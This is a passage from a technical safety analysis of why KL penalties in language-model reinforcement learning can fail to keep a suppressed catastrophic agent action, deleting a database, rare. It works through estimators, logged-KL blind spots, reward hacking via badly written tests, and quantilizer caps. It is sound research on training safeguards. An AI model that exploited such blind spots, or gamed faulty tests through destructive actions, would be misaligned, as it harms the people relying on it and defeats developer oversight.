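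More generally, with n visits per update and a growth rate g, the first deletion is expected when π(c) is near g/n, regardless of the reference probability. If safety training had suppressed deletion to 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁹, the first sample would come 691 updates later, but still when π(c) is near 10⁻⁵. That delay may be enough to keep deletion from returning before a training run of fixed length ends.

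A thousand visits per update is also a high estimate. Shah and colleagues trained with a batch size of 256 and five responses per prompt, which makes at most 1,280 attempts per update, and few developers would devote most of a batch to one hazardous context. With a single visit per update, the first deletion is expected only when π(c) is near 1%. A slower drift helps because the first deletion then comes at a lower probability, 10⁻⁶ for a drift of 0.001 per update with 1,000 visits.

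### Summing over the whole vocabulary

One fix is to compute the KL over the whole vocabulary, not just the sampled actions, in every context the rollouts visit. If we assume for now that deletion is a single token, its log-ratio enters the penalty on each of the 1,000 visits, even if the agent never deletes anything.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) develops this idea with Rao–Blackwellisation, a statistical technique that replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average. The estimator still samples the text, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions instead of using the log-ratio of the sampled token. The paper proves that this estimator is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than that of the plain estimate. The same holds for the paper's gradient estimator.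 The extra sums don't change the order of the running time, because generating a token already requires a calculation over the whole vocabulary.

They tested it on GPT-2 models that learn to write positive film reviews. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation of the KL estimate fell from 0.16 to 0.11, around a mean of 6.76. In reinforcement learning, five runs with the new gradient varied much less than five with the old one. They also trained 18 models with each method at values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. The new method produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL. Reducing noise evidently makes the penalty more reliable, though the task had no rare and dangerous action to suppress.

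For such an action, the main problem is that the penalty's pull is weak, not that it is noisy. Summing over the vocabulary gives the exact gradient on every visit, but that gradient still includes the factor π(c). At π(c) = 10⁻⁵, the pull is 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ per update. It is now steady instead of arriving in one batch out of a hundred, but the drift is still about 110,000 times stronger.

Raising β lowers the balance point, but even a hundredfold increase leaves it at several deletions per update. Suppose the drift acts through c's own logit and β is 0.1, up from 0.001 in the example. The pull on that logit matches a drift of 0.01 only when π(c) reaches 0.64%, which means about six deletions per update. The penalty also raises the logits of the common actions a little, which can at most double its effect on ln π(c), so the balance point lies between 0.33% and 0.64%. At β = 0.001, the pull on c's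 logit never exceeds 0.0052. Even with the rise in the other logits, the penalty could only just offset the drift, and only once the agent deletes on about half of its visits.

These figures are for a step size of one, ten times that of the earlier worked table. For the penalty to match the drift at π(c) = 10⁻⁵, the step would have to be more than 100,000 times larger than that, and larger steps presumably also speed up the drift. When Piskorz and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold in their distillation runs, average accuracy on unrelated tasks dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, compared with a change of at most 1.3 points at the lower rate.

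Distillation experiments support the point that reverse KL can be slow to raise a rare token's probability even when it is summed exactly over the vocabulary. Cho, Jeon and Choo gave a teacher model a list of 64 keys with random codes and trained a student, the same model without the list, to match the teacher's full next-token distributions. The student could not guess the codes, so it initially gave the correct symbols low probability. In the easiest of the four settings they plotted, both forward-KL runs reached the ceiling within 100 steps, while both reverse-KL runs were still climbing at step 400. Larger alphabets, which make each correct symbol less probable, slowed reverse KL further. Whether the training text came from the student or the teacher made little difference.

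Cho, Jeon and Choo found the same with real biomedical articles. One measure was the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer, which is 1 if the student always lists it first. Students trained with reverse KL scored between 0.31 and 0.32, whatever the source of the text, and those trained with forward KL scored between 0.45 and 0.48. These students had to raise the probability of rare tokens, whereas a safety penalty has to stop a rare action from becoming more likely. The factor π(c) appears in both cases, but the outcomes differ because a relapsing action eventually becomes common enough for the penalty to act on it. Cho, Jeon and Choo also stress that their result concerns how fast students learn within a limited budget and that the optimum stays the same.

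Full sums also take more memory. *OPRD* (2026) gives the memory requirement for sampled tokens as batch size times response length, which the full sum multiplies by the vocabulary size. *KL for a KL* (2026) reports that the Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, all of which take part in the backward pass at every position. For 1,000 rollouts of 1,000 tokens each, a program that keeps all the values at once must store about 1.5 × 10¹¹ numbers per model. A 2026 review, *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, reports that open-source libraries generally still use plain sampling.

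Some intermediate versions use fewer resources. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares several by what the program must store for each generated token, from the whole distribution down to nothing beyond the sampled token. One of them draws extra tokens at each position just for the KL estimate. This is useful in a hazardous context because the agent never carries out the extra draws. With 1,000 of them per visit, deletion would show up in the estimate when π(c) is near 10⁻⁸, after about 230 updates. The average pull would be as weak as before, but a developer who logged the draws would have a warning about 700 updates earlier.

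A top-k sum covers only the k most likely tokens, so it leaves out a suppressed action. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) corrects for this by adding one token drawn from the remaining tokens, and proves that the resulting estimate has the same expected gradient as ordinary sampling, with lower variance. If the remaining tokens together hold a thousandth of the probability, a token with probability 10⁻⁵ comes up on average once in 100 draws instead of once in 100,000, but the estimate must then divide its contribution by 1,000.

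### Commands of several tokens

When the command has several tokens, a sum over the vocabulary covers only the next token at the positions that rollouts reach. Amini and colleagues build on an identity for this case. The KL between two models over whole texts is the sum, over every possible beginning, of the policy's probability of that beginning times the KL between the models' next-token distributions after it. The gradient on the token that completes the command therefore contains the probability of the beginning times the probability of that token given the beginning, which is again π(c).

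Splitting the command up thus leaves the average pull about the same but brings back some of the sampling noise. Suppose π(c) is 10⁻⁵ because the agent opens a certain administrative tool on one visit in a thousand, as the reference model does, and then deletes one time in a hundred. With 1,000 visits per update, the agent reaches the position where it chooses between deletion and other commands once on average. In 37% of updates it never gets there, so the full-vocabulary penalty cannot be computed at that position.

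The policy can also drift from the reference model on later tokens without being penalized, because samples rarely reach them. In the earlier example of a three-token command with one chance in a thousand at each token, π(c) rises a millionfold, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, if training elsewhere makes the second and third tokens nearly certain once the first is there. The policy still matches the reference model exactly at the first position, which is the only one of the three that every visit reaches. Cho, Jeon and Choo describe the same obstacle in their code experiments, where a student that got the first symbol wrong received no useful training on the later ones. When it trained on its own text, the student had to learn the symbols from front to back, and this broke down for codes longer than a few dozen tokens.

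The deciding token may come well before anything that looks like deletion. For example, an agent may write in its plan that it will reset the environment, after which both models would almost always delete the database. The command's tokens then have log-ratios near zero and add almost nothing to the penalty. Nearly all of the penalty comes from one word of the plan, and if that word's probability has risen from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the calculation for a single action applies to it unchanged.

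Suppressing the action is harder if the early word is ordinary. In the database example, suppose both models write "reset" 1% of the time, but the policy then deletes with probability 10⁻³ and the reference model with probability 10⁻⁷. Tang and Munos show that the common practice of treating each token's KL as a separate loss produces only part of the gradient, because it ignores how an early token affects the KL at later positions. When they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one, the complete gradient reduced the KL faster than the partial one. In the example, the partial gradient does not push "reset" down, but the complete gradient does, in proportion to the KL that follows the word. With β = 0.001 and a step size of one, the push is about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per update.

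## How the choice of estimator changes the correction

Once a rollout contains a deletion, the strength of the correction depends on how the training code estimates the KL and where it applies the estimate. Some combinations yield the gradient of the reverse KL. The usual GRPO combination yields the gradient of the forward KL, and another amounts to no penalty on average.

### Three estimators

Let L(a) be the log-ratio, as before, and let u(a) be the inverse ratio q(a)/π(a). The three common estimators, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, trace to a 2020 note by John Schulman, are

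$$k_1=L,\qquad k_2=\tfrac{1}{2}L^2,\qquad k_3=u-1+L$$

for each sampled action. The average of k1 over the policy's own samples is the reverse KL by definition. The average of k3 is the same, because u averages to one under the policy. A single k1 value can be negative, whereas k3 never is, and k3 is usually less noisy. k2 is biased, but it comes close when the two models are similar. In a simulation by Tang and Munos, k2 and k3 were both more accurate than k1 with few samples, and k2 fell behind with many because its bias remained.

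For a suppressed action, k3 loses most of this advantage. In the earlier case where only deletion's logit has moved and π(c) has reached 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation of a single sample falls only from 0.029 with k1 to 0.026 with k3. In a batch without a deletion, k3 gives an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which has the right sign but is still too small to serve as a warning in the training log.

### In the reward or in the loss

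The code can use the estimate in two places. It can treat the estimate as a fixed number and subtract β times that number from the reward of the sampled action. Or it can add β times the estimate to the loss and let automatic differentiation find the gradient. Each placement captures only part of the full gradient. A change in the weights alters the estimate for a given action, and it also alters how often the policy samples that action:

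$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[k(a)]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[k(a)\,\nabla\ln\pi(a)]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\nabla k(a)]$$

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states this identity for any function of the sampled output. Putting the KL estimate in the reward produces the first term, while putting it in the loss produces only the second, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step.

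The expected gradients follow from the fact that the average of ∇ln π(a) over the policy's own samples is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one.

- With k1 in the reward, the average is E[L ∇ln π], the gradient of the reverse KL. The missing second term is E[∇ln π], which is zero, so nothing is lost.
- With k1 in the loss, only that zero term remains. The penalty adds noise and has no average effect.
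- With k2 in the loss, differentiating ½L² gives L ∇ln π, which is again the gradient of the reverse KL. A biased estimate of the KL thus has an unbiased gradient.
- With k3 in the loss, the derivative is (1 − u)∇ln π. Its average is −Σ q(a)∇ln π(a), the gradient of the forward KL.
- With k3 in the reward, the average is the gradient of the reverse KL minus the gradient of the forward KL. Training then lowers one divergence and raises the other.

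*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers of methods such as GRPO may have chosen their KL term for how well it estimates the KL's value, although training uses its gradient. Tang and Munos show the difference by multiplying the u − 1 part of k3 by a factor λ. The estimate of the KL stays unbiased for every λ, but when the estimate is in the loss, the penalty's expected gradient is proportional to λ. At λ = 0 the estimator is k1 and the expected gradient is zero. Tang and Munos therefore call the regularising effect of k3 in the loss incidental, since it comes entirely from a term meant to reduce noise.

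### The first sampled deletion

Suppose the policy samples its first deletion when π(c) is 10⁻⁵ and q(c) is 10⁻⁹. The sample adds ∇ln π(c), multiplied by a weight, to the penalty's gradient. A positive weight makes deletion less likely. The last column of the table gives the weight when the reference model assigns deletion a higher probability than the policy does.

| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient | Weight if π(c) = 10⁻⁵, q(c) = 10⁻⁹ | Weight if π(c) = 10⁻⁹, q(c) = 10⁻³ |
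|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | 9.2 | −13.8 |
| k2 in the loss | Reverse KL | 9.2 | −13.8 |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | 1 | 1 |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | 1 | about −10⁶ |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | 8.2 | about +10⁶ |

At β = 0.001, k1 in the reward pushes against the deletion with a strength of 0.0092, and k3 in the loss with a strength of 0.001. Both are much smaller than a task reward of 1, so if the deletion passes a badly written test and earns an advantage of 1, the sample makes deletion more likely on net under either estimator.

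k1 and k3 in the loss give the first deletion the same weight, though only k3 has an average effect. The difference lies in the other samples. With k1, every sampled action gets a weight of 1, and each sample of a common action raises deletion's probability very slightly. Over 100,000 visits these small increases cancel the one large decrease. With k3, an action whose probability matches the reference model's gets a weight of zero, so nothing cancels the decrease.

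The weight of k3 in the loss is 1 − q(c)/π(c), so it cannot exceed 1, however strongly safety training suppressed the action. If q(c) were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, k1 in the reward would have a weight of 219, while k3 in the loss would still have a weight of 1. For small departures from the reference model, the two weights are nearly equal. At a log-ratio of 0.1, they are 0.100 for k1 and 0.095 for k3.

This ceiling makes a relapse harder to stop. At β = 0.1, k3 in the loss halts the running example's drift only once π(c) has reached 5% to 10%, whereas the reverse KL halts it at 0.33% to 0.64%. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss can never offset this drift.

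The optimum changes too. Tang and Munos give the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the forward KL as

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\beta\,q(a)}{\nu-r(a)}$$

where the constant ν exceeds every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose deletion earns d more than every other action in the hazardous context. If d is clearly larger than β, the formula gives π(c) ≈ 1 − β/d for any very small q(c). At β = 0.001, an advantage of 0.002 is enough to make deletion as likely as all the other actions together. Under the reverse KL, the same outcome takes an advantage of 0.0207, or 0.23 if q(c) is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Stronger suppression therefore raises the reward needed for a relapse under the reverse KL, but it adds almost nothing under the forward KL. A developer who believes the code enforces the reverse KL could badly overestimate how much protection the safety-trained reference gives against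 a faulty reward.

Repairing GRPO by moving k1 into the reward can create a new problem, because GRPO usually divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards. Yao and colleagues show that subtracting a KL penalty before this division changes the objective. In a group of 16 attempts with equal task rewards, and equal log-ratios except for one attempt that contains a deletion, the penalty is the only source of variation. The deletion then gets an advantage of −√15, about −3.9, whatever the value of β, which is a strong correction. But in groups without a deletion, the division inflates ordinary differences in log-ratio in the same way, and Yao and colleagues report that training with this placement collapsed.

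Their alternative computes the advantages from the task reward alone, then subtracts from each token's advantage β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. In the earlier example, the penalty on the word "reset" in the agent's plan therefore also includes the log-ratios of the deletion that follows, which k3 in the loss leaves out. On mathematics tasks, the method raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts in their main large-model setting, and it kept the policy closer to the reference model than penalties in the loss did.

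### When the reference model favours the action

The reference model may assign deletion a higher probability than the policy does. This could happen if developers safety-train the policy but keep an earlier model as the reference. Suppose q(c) is 10⁻³ and π(c) is 10⁻⁹. Any working penalty towards this reference model raises the probability of deletion, but how it does so depends heavily on the estimator.

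With k1 in the reward, the first sampled deletion has a weight of −13.8, which at β = 0.001 acts as a bonus of 0.014. With k3 in the loss, the weight is close to −10⁶ because u is a million. At the same β, the upward push is 1,000 times that of a task reward of 1. Gradient clipping, which shortens a batch's gradient when it is too long, would limit the size of the step but not change its direction, so that one sample could largely determine the direction of the whole batch's update.

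The average effect is modest because the policy so rarely samples the action. With 1,000 visits per update, a deletion with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about once in a million updates. The product of its probability and its weight is 10⁻³, which equals q(c). But at π(c) = 10⁻⁵, a deletion appears about once in 100 updates, with a weight of −99.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the same problem in the company's own training of large models. When a sampled token is much less likely under the policy than under the reference model, k3's gradient gives it an unbounded weight. According to the company, the resulting noisy updates accumulate, degrade later samples and make training unstable.

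Putting k3 in the reward reverses the effect. When the policy samples a neglected action that the reference model favours, the action receives a penalty of about a million times β and becomes even rarer. For small departures from the reference model, the reverse and forward parts of the gradient cancel, so almost nothing pulls the policy back. Any useful action that the policy has begun to neglect is also made rarer, even though this effect might seem welcome for deletion.

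### Training runs with different estimators

Tang and Munos checked the derivations on small problems where they could calculate the true gradient. When the policy started far from the reference model, using k1 in the loss let the KL grow over time, probably because the random updates made the parameters drift. Using k3 in the loss reduced the KL, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, training with k3 in the loss converged to the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one, and larger samples did not remove the gap.

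Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in language-model training, placing each estimator either in the reward or in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 questions from the MATH dataset, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They computed the advantage without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the problem caused by that division did not arise.

k1 in the loss should have behaved like training without a penalty. In some runs it did, but others became unstable, which the researchers attribute to the added noise. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. For Qwen, the paper is inconsistent about β = 0.1: the text counts that run as stable and a figure caption lists it as unstable. k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse in both models at every β. The other two combinations trained stably, including k3 in the loss despite its different objective.

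Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, after 250 training steps. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average scores were higher with k1 in the reward, by a relative 6.2% on two mathematics benchmarks and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gain was larger in mathematics (15.9%) than in the sciences (3.7%). The forward KL stayed lower in the Qwen runs with k3 in the loss, as the derivation predicts, but they say this does not explain the difference in scores.

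They also put the estimate in the reward and the loss at once. This supplies both terms of the full gradient. For k3, the two weights add up to

$$(u-1+L)+(1-u)=L$$

and the troublesome u disappears. In 150-step runs with Qwen at β = 0.1, k3 in both places did best on the science questions and k1 in the reward did best in mathematics. Every combination with an unbiased gradient beat k3 in the loss.

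These studies measure accuracy, stability and how closely training follows the intended mathematics, but they don't track unsafe actions. Raising β lowered the scores of both stable combinations, and in a further test on code reasoning, training without a KL penalty did best. The results therefore favour k1 in the reward for training capable models, but the argument that it restrains deletion depends on the weights derived above.

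### Rollouts from an older policy

The derivations so far assume that the current policy produced every rollout. But developers often split a large batch of rollouts into several updates, or let one set of machines generate rollouts while another trains. The samples then come from an older policy, π_old. According to PyTorch's TorchRL documentation, k3 is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy whose probabilities enter the formula. On other tokens, its average is still non-negative but no longer estimates either KL.

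The standard remedy is an importance weight, w = π(a)/π_old(a), which makes up for how often the old policy sampled each action. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO's KL term lacks this weight. *DeepSeek-V3.2* adds it, multiplying k3 by w inside the loss. Because w also depends on the current policy, differentiating the product gives

$$\nabla(w\,k_3)=w\,(k_3+1-u)\,\nabla\ln\pi(a)=w\,L\,\nabla\ln\pi(a)$$

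This is the same cancellation as when k3 is in both places. The correction therefore matters even when the current policy produced the rollouts, because w then equals 1 but its derivative still turns the forward-KL gradient into the reverse-KL one. For a first deletion at π(c) = 10⁻⁵, the deletion's weight in the gradient rises from 1 to 9.2. For the reference model that favours deletion, it shrinks from −10⁶ to −13.8.

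The age of the rollouts affects the correction to c less than the direction of the KL does. In the running example, π(c) grows by 1% per update, so a policy 20 updates old produces about 18% fewer deletions than the current one. Without an importance weight, the expected correction on the sampled deletions is therefore about 18% too weak. Using k3 in the loss instead of k1 in the reward makes the correction about 89% too weak.

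Correcting each token separately still does not give the exact gradient for a whole response, which requires the product of all the token ratios. This product varies enormously. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the current policy than under the one that generated them, the product is about 21,000. Shah and colleagues note that all four of their combinations are biased for this reason when the rollouts are old. They tested the combinations on arithmetic puzzles with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, at β = 0.005 and three levels of delay. Two of them, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, kept training stable where it was unstable without a penalty, and the other two did not.

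*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why k1 in the reward can work without importance weights. At the optimum of the reverse-KL objective, the reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every response that the reference model could produce. If training subtracts the group average of this quantity, every advantage at the optimum is zero, whichever policy generated the samples. Old rollouts then do not push the policy away from the optimum, although their gradient may be wrong elsewhere. The result concerns where training can settle, so it does not limit how high π(c) may rise on the way there.

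Two other measures in *DeepSeek-V3.2* affect a suppressed action. The first removes the reward term for below-average attempts that the current policy has become much less likely to produce. If such an attempt contains a deletion, the update loses the negative reward and keeps only the KL term, which is about a hundred times weaker at β = 0.001. The second is top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, so rollouts leave out extremely unlikely tokens. If p were 0.99 and deletion were the least likely token, deletion could not appear in a rollout until π(c) passed 1%. In the running example, that happens around update 1,612. By then, an agent deployed without the same cut-off would delete the database on one visit in a hundred.

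## How much catastrophic behaviour a KL limit still allows

Even if training overcame every difficulty with sampling and estimators and reached the exact optimum of the penalised objective, deletion might still be common, because its probability at the optimum depends on its reward and on β as well as on the reference model. Developers who cap the KL instead of fixing β have a related problem, since even a small KL allows a surprising number of deletions.

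### The penalty strength that keeps deletion rare

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, takes only a few steps to derive the formula for π* that Korbak and colleagues give. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

$$r(a)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}+1\right)-\lambda=0$$

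so π*(a) is q(a)e^{r(a)/β} times a factor that is the same for every action. The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, which rules out any other maximum. The common factor cancels when we compare deletion with a common safe action a₀, such as asking first:

$$\frac{\pi^*(c)}{\pi^*(a_0)}=\frac{q(c)}{q(a_0)}\,e^{d/\beta},\qquad d=r(c)-r(a_0)$$

Deletion therefore stays rarer than a₀ only if d, deletion's reward advantage over a₀, is less than β ln(q(a₀)/q(c)). With q(c) at 10⁻⁹ and q(a₀) close to 1, the logarithm is 20.7, so at β = 0.001 d must be below 0.0207. If d is 1, the gap between passing and failing a test, β must be above 0.048 to keep deletion rarer than a₀.

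That threshold only makes deletion less likely than asking first, which is a low standard. If deletion passes the test and everything else fails, the optimum looks like this:

| β | π*(c) |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 98.6% |
| 0.05 | 33% |
| 0.06 | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.2 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Keeping the probability of deletion below one in a million takes a β of about 0.145. In theory, this penalty still leaves room for learning. A correct solution that the reference model finds 1% of the time could rise to 91%, but one it finds once in 10,000 attempts would only reach 9%. Stronger suppression helps only gradually, since squaring q(c), from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸, halves the β that a given advantage requires.

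All of this assumes that training reaches the optimum, and Fan does not claim that practical algorithms do. Korbak and colleagues show that maximising the objective amounts to minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the optimum. With the constants filled in,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

This identity means that a policy can take a rare catastrophic action far more often than the optimum does and still score almost as well. Suppose deleting the database earns no more reward than any other action, so that π*(c) is 10⁻⁹, and β is 0.001. A policy that deletes it on 1% of visits and otherwise matches the optimum falls short of the best possible objective by only 0.00015. Few developers could see a difference that small in a training curve, so a run that appears to have converged on a safe optimum can still be ten million times too likely to delete the database.

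### What a KL value permits in one context

Some developers choose a value for the KL and adjust β to hold the policy near it, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some of their experiments. The most that such a limit allows is easy to calculate. The cheapest way to raise the probability of deletion to p is to scale down all other actions in proportion, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=p\ln\frac{p}{q(c)}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q(c)}$$

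When p is small but much larger than q(c), this is roughly p ln(p/q(c)). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same approximation. If q(c) is 10⁻⁹, a KL limit of 0.1 nats in the hazardous context allows a π(c) of about 0.7%, almost seven million times the reference value. A limit of 0.01 nats allows 0.08%, and a limit of 1 nat allows 5.9%. Keeping π(c) below one in a million would require a limit of 6 × 10⁻⁶ nats. Squaring q(c), to 10⁻¹⁸, helps even less here than it did with β, since a limit of 0.1 nats would still allow 0.3%.

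Kwa and colleagues use this arithmetic to show a more general result. It applies when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that the probability of very high rewards falls off more slowly than any exponential. In that case, for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit by making extreme rewards slightly more common.

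For example, suppose the reference model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t². For t = 10⁶, this probability is 10⁻¹². A policy that raises the probability to 10⁻⁵ gains at least 10 in average reward, at a KL of about 0.00015. For t = 10⁹, raising the probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁸ yields the same gain at a KL of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A database agent could face such a reward if developers rewarded it for each gigabyte of storage freed and one deletion freed more than years of careful tidying.

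If rewards are light-tailed, limiting the KL also limits the gain in average reward, and the gain goes to zero as the KL does. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed on the whole. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, they also searched for token strings with unusually high reward. The best string was so improbable under Llama 2-chat that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL of 13.35 nats, yet would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

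A deletion command is a much better example because it is short. If the reference model produces it with probability 10⁻⁹, the trained model can produce it 1% of the time at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A pass-or-fail reward cannot have heavy tails, so it rules out the unlimited gains in the theorem, but it does not change how likely the catastrophic action can become at a given KL.

### Averages over many contexts

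Training logs usually record an average KL over all the contexts the policy visits. If the agent deletes the database every time it enters the hazardous context, the KL there is ln 10⁹, or 20.7 nats. If one context in 1,000 is hazardous, this adds only 0.021 nats to the average. With an average of 0.1 nats, the agent could always delete the database in about one context out of 200. The average excludes contexts that training never visits.

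With a fixed β, the optimal policy in a hazardous context depends only on the rewards there, however rare the context is, provided that the policy can behave differently in each context. If a controller instead adjusts β to reach a target average KL, and ordinary tasks use little of that allowance, it keeps lowering β until the policy has moved far enough. The lower β also applies in the hazardous context, where it gives less protection against a flawed reward.

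Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (January 2026) describes a related problem in agents that use tools. During long training runs, the loss, reward, entropy and global KL all remained stable while the tails of the log-ratio distribution grew. The 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio per token stayed steady or fell in text-only contexts, but kept growing in contexts that follow a tool call.

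Microsoft's explanation is that tool results take the agent into situations it could not have reached through its own text, where the reference model often gives low probability to what the policy does. As training goes on, the agent spends more time in these situations, and a few extreme probability ratios come to dominate the updates. Microsoft reproduced the pattern in a small experiment with an open-weight model, where restricting the tools' outputs suppressed the growth. It describes these experiments as short and limited in scale and makes no claim about exact thresholds.

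This is direct evidence that average KL can stay stable while the policy moves further from the reference model in contexts where an agent acts on the world. The measurements cover log-ratios of all kinds, harmless or not, so they are not evidence about suppressed actions. Even the finer diagnostic would miss a suppressed action that was just starting to return, because a 95th percentile leaves out the top 5% of sampled tokens, and a deletion with probability 10⁻⁵ would rarely be sampled at all.

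### Limits on the probability ratio

Other measures of distance treat rare actions quite differently. The χ² divergence, for example, averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\|q)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{q(a)}-1$$

The table gives the highest π(c) that each limit allows in a single context.

| Limit | If q(c) = 10⁻⁹ | If q(c) = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
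| Forward KL of 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Reverse KL of 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| χ² of 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| No action more than ten times likelier | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a limit on this distance is the only constraint, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. They therefore regard KL as the better choice for safety. The reverse KL becomes infinite if the policy can take an action that the reference model gives zero probability. But when the action is merely very rare, a limit on the reverse KL is much closer in strength to the weak limits than to the strong ones.

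The idea of capping the ratio comes from work on quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor introduced in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2015). Taylor was looking for an alternative to agents that maximise a goal whose description leaves something out. One of her examples is an agent that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

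A quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by reward, keeps the top fraction f of the probability and samples from what remains. No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the base distribution (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). If f is a tenth, the probability of deletion can rise from 10⁻⁹ to at most 10⁻⁸, whatever reward deletion earns.

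The cap also limits harm that the reward misses. Suppose the reward never understates an action's true value and overstates it by at most k on average under the base distribution. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least its average reward minus k/f. If deletion does a million units of damage that the reward ignores, the expected damage per visit is 0.001 units under the reference model and at most 0.01 under a tenfold cap, while a reverse KL limit of 0.1 would allow 6,800. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same maximum ratio has a better guarantee.

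These results show that KL alone is a poor measure of how often a policy might delete. A quantilizer that keeps exactly the top tenth has a reverse KL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and deletes at most once in 100 million visits, while a policy with a KL of only 0.1 may delete on one visit in 150. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective also has a ratio cap. It can make no action more than e^{R/β} times as likely as under the reference model, where R is the range of the rewards. For pass-or-fail rewards, a tenfold cap requires a β of at least 0.43. At β = 0.05, the cap is nearly 500 million.

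Carey also showed that if the reward may understate performance by any amount, as well as overstate it, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. In tests on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, with deliberately faulty rewards, quantilizers did better than agents that simply maximised the reward. A quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations was clearly better than plain imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The networks had learned from at most a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution to which the theory applies.

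For a language-model agent, the cap must cover a whole attempt. If each token can become up to ten times more likely, a three-token command can become a thousand times more likely, and over hundreds of steps the increase is practically unlimited. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) extends quantilizers to tasks with many steps, where some states give false rewards. Its agent chooses at random among whole policies that lead to high-reward states. The guarantee on true reward is weak when the agent can spend only a small part of its time in high-reward states, although it still rules out the worst case.

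### What the safety-drift theorems guarantee

Cho and colleagues, who proved that the optimum preserves the reference model's safety rate if safety and success are independent, also derived what happens when they are not. They treat each output as a token path, a broad pattern of reasoning or action, followed by the particular tokens. For a given task, every path r has a fixed chance of success g(r) and a fixed chance of being safe s(r), which training cannot alter. Training can only change how often the model takes each path. With success as the reward, the optimum multiplies the probability of each path by w(r) = e^{g(r)/β} and normalises. The change in the safety rate is then

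$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_q[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_q(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_q[w]}$$

The paper gives the size of the right-hand side as an upper bound, but the two sides are equal by algebra. Training improves safety if successful paths tend to be safe and worsens it if they tend to be unsafe. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero.

In the database example, suppose deletion is the only unsafe path and also the only one that passes the test. At β = 0.05, its weight w is e²⁰, or about 4.9 × 10⁸, and every other weight is 1. The covariance is −0.485 and the average weight is 1.485. Their ratio is −0.33, so the safety rate falls by 33 percentage points, which matches the earlier table.

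A developer could not discover this dependence by sampling the reference model. A million attempts in the hazardous context would almost certainly contain no deletion, so the sample covariance would be exactly zero. Cho and colleagues expect a well-designed reward to produce independence, for instance by being zero outside the intended task. That seems reasonable for mathematics, but data from the reference model cannot confirm independence for a suppressed action, so developers have to establish it by examining the reward.

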